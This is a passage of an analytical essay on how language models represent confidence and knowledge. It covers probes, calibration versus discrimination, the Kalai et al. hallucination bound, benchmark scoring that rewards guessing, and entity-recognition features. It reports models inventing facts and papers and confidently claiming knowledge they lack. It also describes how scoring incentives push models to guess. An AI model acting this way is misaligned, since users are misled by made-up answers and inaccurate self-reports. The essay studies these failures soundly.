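| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.041 | About 0 | 0.002 |

The first score multiplies the probabilities of the pieces of the answer. Long answers do badly on it, so the second score takes an average per piece. An answer of two pieces, each with a probability of 0.5, scores 0.25 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second. The third score is Kadavath's. The last comes from a probe that the researchers trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's hidden states.

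The scores disagree partly because they measure different things. The first two measure how likely the model is to write certain words, so "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" split the probability between them although both are right. The third measures correctness, but it incoherently gives 98% to both Volvo Buses and BMW Group, when only one of them can have made the bus. The probe ranks the two right answers highest, but gives each a probability below 50%.

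The probability of a word can also come from several sources. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of language models, describes how researchers in 2025 traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to a question about Michael Jordan's sport. Features specific to Jordan made "basketball" more likely, but so did a general pathway triggered by the word "sport", so part of the model's apparent confidence had nothing to do with Jordan. The researchers also often found features that become active just before a likely word and make that word less likely. They suspect these features regulate confidence but are uncertain about their exact role.

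Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Such variation is good evidence that a model is guessing, but agreement is weaker evidence that it knows. When they asked the same model ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the right answer is 1.

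One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on several scales and got poor results, though they note that it has worked better for reasoning tasks. Freedman and Toni cite their earlier work, in which models stated probabilities that broke basic rules of probability. These results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that stated probabilities predict the decisions of the best models, because a model can act on a probability that is a bad estimate of how often it is right.

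Models also differ in how well they report on themselves, which is a reason not to treat "what models can report" as a single ability. In Freedman and Toni's test of stated reasons, GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning named the factor inferred to have driven its choice in 72% to 85% of cases, depending on the subject, compared with 37% to 55% for GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning.

### Right answers that never come out

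Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as ranking right answers above wrong ones. They pair each right answer to a question with each plausible wrong one. A model's degree of knowledge, relative to a way of scoring answers, is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher, averaged over all wordings of the question. The bus question has two right answers and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs. The word probabilities rank three pairs correctly, the adjusted word probabilities two, the probability of "True" five, and the probe all eight.

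A model knows a fact fully if it ranks the right answer above the wrong one in every pair. By the probe's scores, Gemma fully knows who made the bus, although the top answer scored only 46.5%. A model that scored the right author of a book at 2% and everyone else at 1% would also fully know who wrote it. Full knowledge in this sense requires much less than outright belief. It resembles the relative confidence that *Defining Knowledge* counts as belief, and neither definition requires the model to have grounds for its ranking.

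The researchers applied the definition to about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three models with seven to nine billion weights. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from each model and had a language model grade them. If the true answer was missing, they added it. The probe ranked answers better than any score based on the model's outputs, for every model and every kind of question. Its average advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

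For 56% of questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Chance is an unlikely explanation if the 1,000 attempts produced many different wrong answers, because a random ranking would put the true answer above a hundred different wrong ones only about 1% of the time.

| How the answer was chosen | Share correct |
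|---|---|
| The model's usual answer | 21.2% |
| The probe's favourite among the 1,000 | 23.7% |
| The same, with the true answer added if it was missing | 32.0% |
| A perfect judge's choice among the 1,000 | 44.3% |

The gap between the second row and the last represents about a fifth of the questions, for which the model produced a right answer but the probe failed to pick it out. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have been guessing on these. With 1,000 attempts, a model can produce the name of an author's husband by luck.

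The probe is good evidence that the model's hidden states carry the information, because the researchers kept the tested facts out of its training. But it doesn't show that the model was sure of the answers it never gave, since they trained the probe with about 2,000 labelled questions and nothing in the model consults it. Kate, the panicking examinee, wrote "1603", whereas the model failed to give these answers in 1,000 attempts. If knowing is a capacity to get things right, as Ryle thought, the model has at most a capacity that somebody else can use.

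The probability of "True" is better evidence of assurance, because the model produces it when asked. In every test, it ranked answers better than the other output-based scores. These models can apparently recognize some facts they are unlikely to recall, as people do in multiple-choice exams.

The study has limits that affect whether its results show knowledge. It used one wording per question, although the definition calls for all of them, and it did not test related facts, such as whether a model that picks Volvo Buses also knows that the B58 is a bus. The method also takes a lot of computation, so the researchers did not try larger models.

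### Good calibration, poor discrimination

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets the same 66 right: 54 of the 60 easier ones and 12 of the 40 harder ones. They differ only in their confidence. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

| | Confidence | Calibrated? | Discrimination |
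|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 66% on every question | Yes | 0.50 |
| Model B | 90% on the easier questions, 30% on the harder ones | Yes | 0.82 |
| Model C | 99% on the easier questions, 95% on the harder ones | No | 0.82 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The same is true of the forecaster in the seaside town who ignores the wind. Model C's confidence ranks its answers as well as model B's does, but it averages 97.4% when only 66% of the answers are right.

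An engineer who has model C's record can correct its confidence by reading 99% as 90% and 95% as 30%. She can't do this for model A, because its confidence contains no information about which answers are wrong. Poor calibration is therefore the easier fault to fix from outside. But after the fix, the assurance that a "95%" answer is probably wrong belongs to the engineer, or to the model and her correction together, rather than to the model alone.

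A model can be well calibrated and still not tell the user how confident it is. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% confident on each of fifty questions, gets 35 right, and writes "The answer is X" every time. It is calibrated, but a user who trusts every answer will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling proposes matching the wording to the confidence, with flat statements above 90%, qualified ones between 60% and 80%, and open doubt below 60%. This would help model B's users a great deal. Model A would qualify every answer in the same way, which would be more honest but would not help users tell which answers to doubt.

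### Why a well-trained model makes things up

A model that cannot tell real birthdays from false ones will state some false birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They assume that the text contains no errors, which favours the model.

Let V be the set of plausible statements that are valid and E the set of plausible statements that are false. The theorem compares writing with sorting. In the sorting test, half the statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and half are random members of E. The researchers turn the model into a sorter by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

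share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the share of the model's own statements that lie above the threshold and the share of statements in the training source that do.

Suppose the text consists of the birthdays of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 false ones. A model has learned 600 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of the other 400 people. Each learned birthday gets a probability of 1/1,000, far above the threshold of 1/364,000. Each date for the other people gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold. As a sorter, the model therefore rejects the 40% of valid statements it hasn't learned and accepts no false ones, so it gets 20% of the test wrong. Both shares in δ are 60%, so δ is zero. According to the theorem,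 at least 39.7% of what the model writes must be false. The actual figure is 39.9%.

The proof has two parts. If the sorter accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes such statements at least as often as they turn up among random false ones. If the sorter rejects valid statements, the model gives them less probability than they should have, at most 1/|E| each and so at most |V|/|E| in total. Apart from the allowance for δ, the rest of the probability they should have had must go to falsehoods.

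Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is not zero, the model could fit the text better by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down. Kalai and colleagues compare δ with Dawid's calibration, but δ is a much weaker check. It tests only a single threshold, and a model that gives every statement the same probability passes it.

The model in the example could avoid errors by writing "I don't know" about the 400 people. But then all its output would lie above the threshold, compared with 60% of the text, so δ would be 40% and the bound would fall to zero. A model calibrated to the text must therefore make things up. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after further training. This fits the view of Kalai and colleagues that pretraining naturally produces calibration and that later training can disturb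 it.

An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), proved a similar bound for facts that follow no pattern, in a simpler setting without questions or the option of "I don't know". For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new as the share of past observations that occurred only once.

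The 20% is approximate because the 2025 version subtracts 2/364 for the number of wrong dates and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for the size of the training data, where *N* is the number of examples. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error is 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for a hundred million.

Not every error comes from a missing fact. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's error to a poor model, meaning that a better model with similar data could succeed.

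The theorem is about a sorter that an observer builds from the model's probabilities, so it doesn't require the model to be sure of anything. It implies that if the sorter sorts badly, the model will write falsehoods. But the model may still write falsehoods when the sorter sorts well, as Gekhman and colleagues found with answers that models could recognize but not produce.

Kalai and colleagues deny that made-up answers are inevitable. A program could answer some questions using a database and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong. Like the lookup table, it would avoid falsehoods by giving up nearly everything people want from a language model. A model that declined to answer only when it didn't know would be more useful. Their theorem allows for such a model but does not show how to build one.

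Researchers also disagree about what the fault is. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) distinguishes output that evidence supports, such as a retrieved passage or an explicit calculation, from output that comes only from what the model learned in training. On this account, the model fails when it presents the second kind as if it were the first. Suppose the model guesses the birthdays of the 400 people. About one guess in 365 will be right, and Kalai and colleagues would not count it as an error. On the 2026 paper's account, a right guess can be as much of a failure as a wrong one, which fits the requirement that knowledge must not be lucky. But a model that recalls "Vienna" has no evidence in front of it either, so we need some way to tell when memory is enough support.

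### Why guessing pays

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to make them say fewer false things. Kalai and colleagues think that the usual tests work against this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at give credit only for correct answers and none for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a made-up claim. If a wrong answer loses no points, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

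They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3,

which is above zero only if *p* is above 75%. At 80% the model gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and at 70% it loses 0.2. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but that contradicts its own formula and would put the break-even point at two thirds.)

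Without penalties, models A, B and C all score 66 by answering everything, and model B would drop to 54 if it declined the harder questions. With the 3-point penalty and a rule of answering only above 75%, the order changes:

- Model A declines every question and scores 0.
- Model B answers the 60 easier questions and scores 54 − 18 = 36.
- Model C answers everything and scores 66 − 102 = −36.

Only model B has both the calibration and the discrimination to profit from the option of abstaining.

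A tester can vary the threshold and check whether the model answers more questions when the penalty for mistakes is low and fewer when it is high. Kalai and colleagues call the right pattern behavioural calibration, and say that existing models may or may not have it. Checking for it seems a better test of assurance than a probe, because a probe can detect confidence that the model never uses. It is also better than asking for a percentage, which the model might state and then ignore. But an engineer could produce the same behaviour with a separate probe that blocks doubtful answers, and the assurance would then belong to the combined system.

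The argument is weakest in its step from scoring to behaviour. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best way for a test-taker to earn points. They don't show how much benchmarks shape models, for example by training two copies of a model under different scoring and comparing how often they guess. DeVilling instead blames the preferences of human raters, and cites work in which rewarding "I don't know" made models more truthful but seemingly less helpful. If DeVilling is right, changing how benchmarks are scored will help only partly, because it won't change the raters' preferences.

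The scoring is also coarse. A birthday off by a day loses as many points as one off by six months. A model gains nothing by distinguishing 80% confidence from 99% when the threshold is 75%. A logarithmic score would reward the distinction, but it would require the model to state a probability. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories, but they think three are better than two.

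### Familiar names

Some models contain a signal that affects whether they answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found it with sparse autoencoders, which break up a model's hidden state into a small number of features from a large dictionary. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

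Across all four subjects, some features responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguished *12 Angry Men* from "20 Angry Men", and "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended and found, as expected, that the features for unknown names were more active on these.

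To test whether Gemma 2 2B uses these features, the researchers changed them and asked the model 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined almost every question when they strengthened the feature for unknown names, and far fewer than usual when they removed that feature from its weights. When they strengthened the feature for known names, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a fictitious basketball player. They could also make it decline a question about a famous player. The feature for unknown names seems to work partly by weakening the mechanism that fetches facts about a name. The effects were similar but smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

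Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for "can't answer the question" are active by default when the model is in the assistant role, and features for familiar names or known answers suppress them. The model's default is therefore "I don't know", rather like a KWIK learner's. But a KWIK learner answers only when its data determine the answer, while a familiar name can suppress the model's default even though it does little to determine the answer.

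This is closer to self-assurance than anything a probe can show, since the signal changes what the model does. But the signal can reflect familiarity with a name rather than knowledge of the answer. Anthropic's researchers describe a case in which the model invented a paper, apparently because it recognized the author's name and wrongly guessed that it could name something the author had written.

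The signal also has little influence on what the model writes about itself. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma questions of the form "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", and it tended to answer "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening either feature changed these answers only slightly. So a model can decline to answer a question about a player and, in another conversation, claim to know him.

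In a separate experiment, Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that predict errors on the questions a model does answer. The best one in an older model, Gemma 2B, could be measured before the model began its answer and scored 0.732 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. In ordinary text, it responded to sentences such as one reporting that the cause of a fire was still under investigation, so it may represent the general idea of something unknown. This feature is more relevant than name recognition because it concerns the particular question. But the evidence is a correlation, and the feature misses many errors.

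Brink and colleagues built a probe to separate recall from reading, and it remained 92% to 99% accurate on two other collections of questions. It has the same weakness when used as a guide to truth, because a model that draws on the right source can still get the answer wrong.

One could test whether a model keeps track of which facts it has, and not just which names it recognizes, by asking about obscure details of famous people's lives, such as Michael Jordan's shoe size at the age of twelve. The model will tend to answer if it is guided by the name, and will decline if it is guided by whether it has the fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed in this way when it invented a paper. Anthropic's researchers conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated mechanisms for keeping track of what they know.
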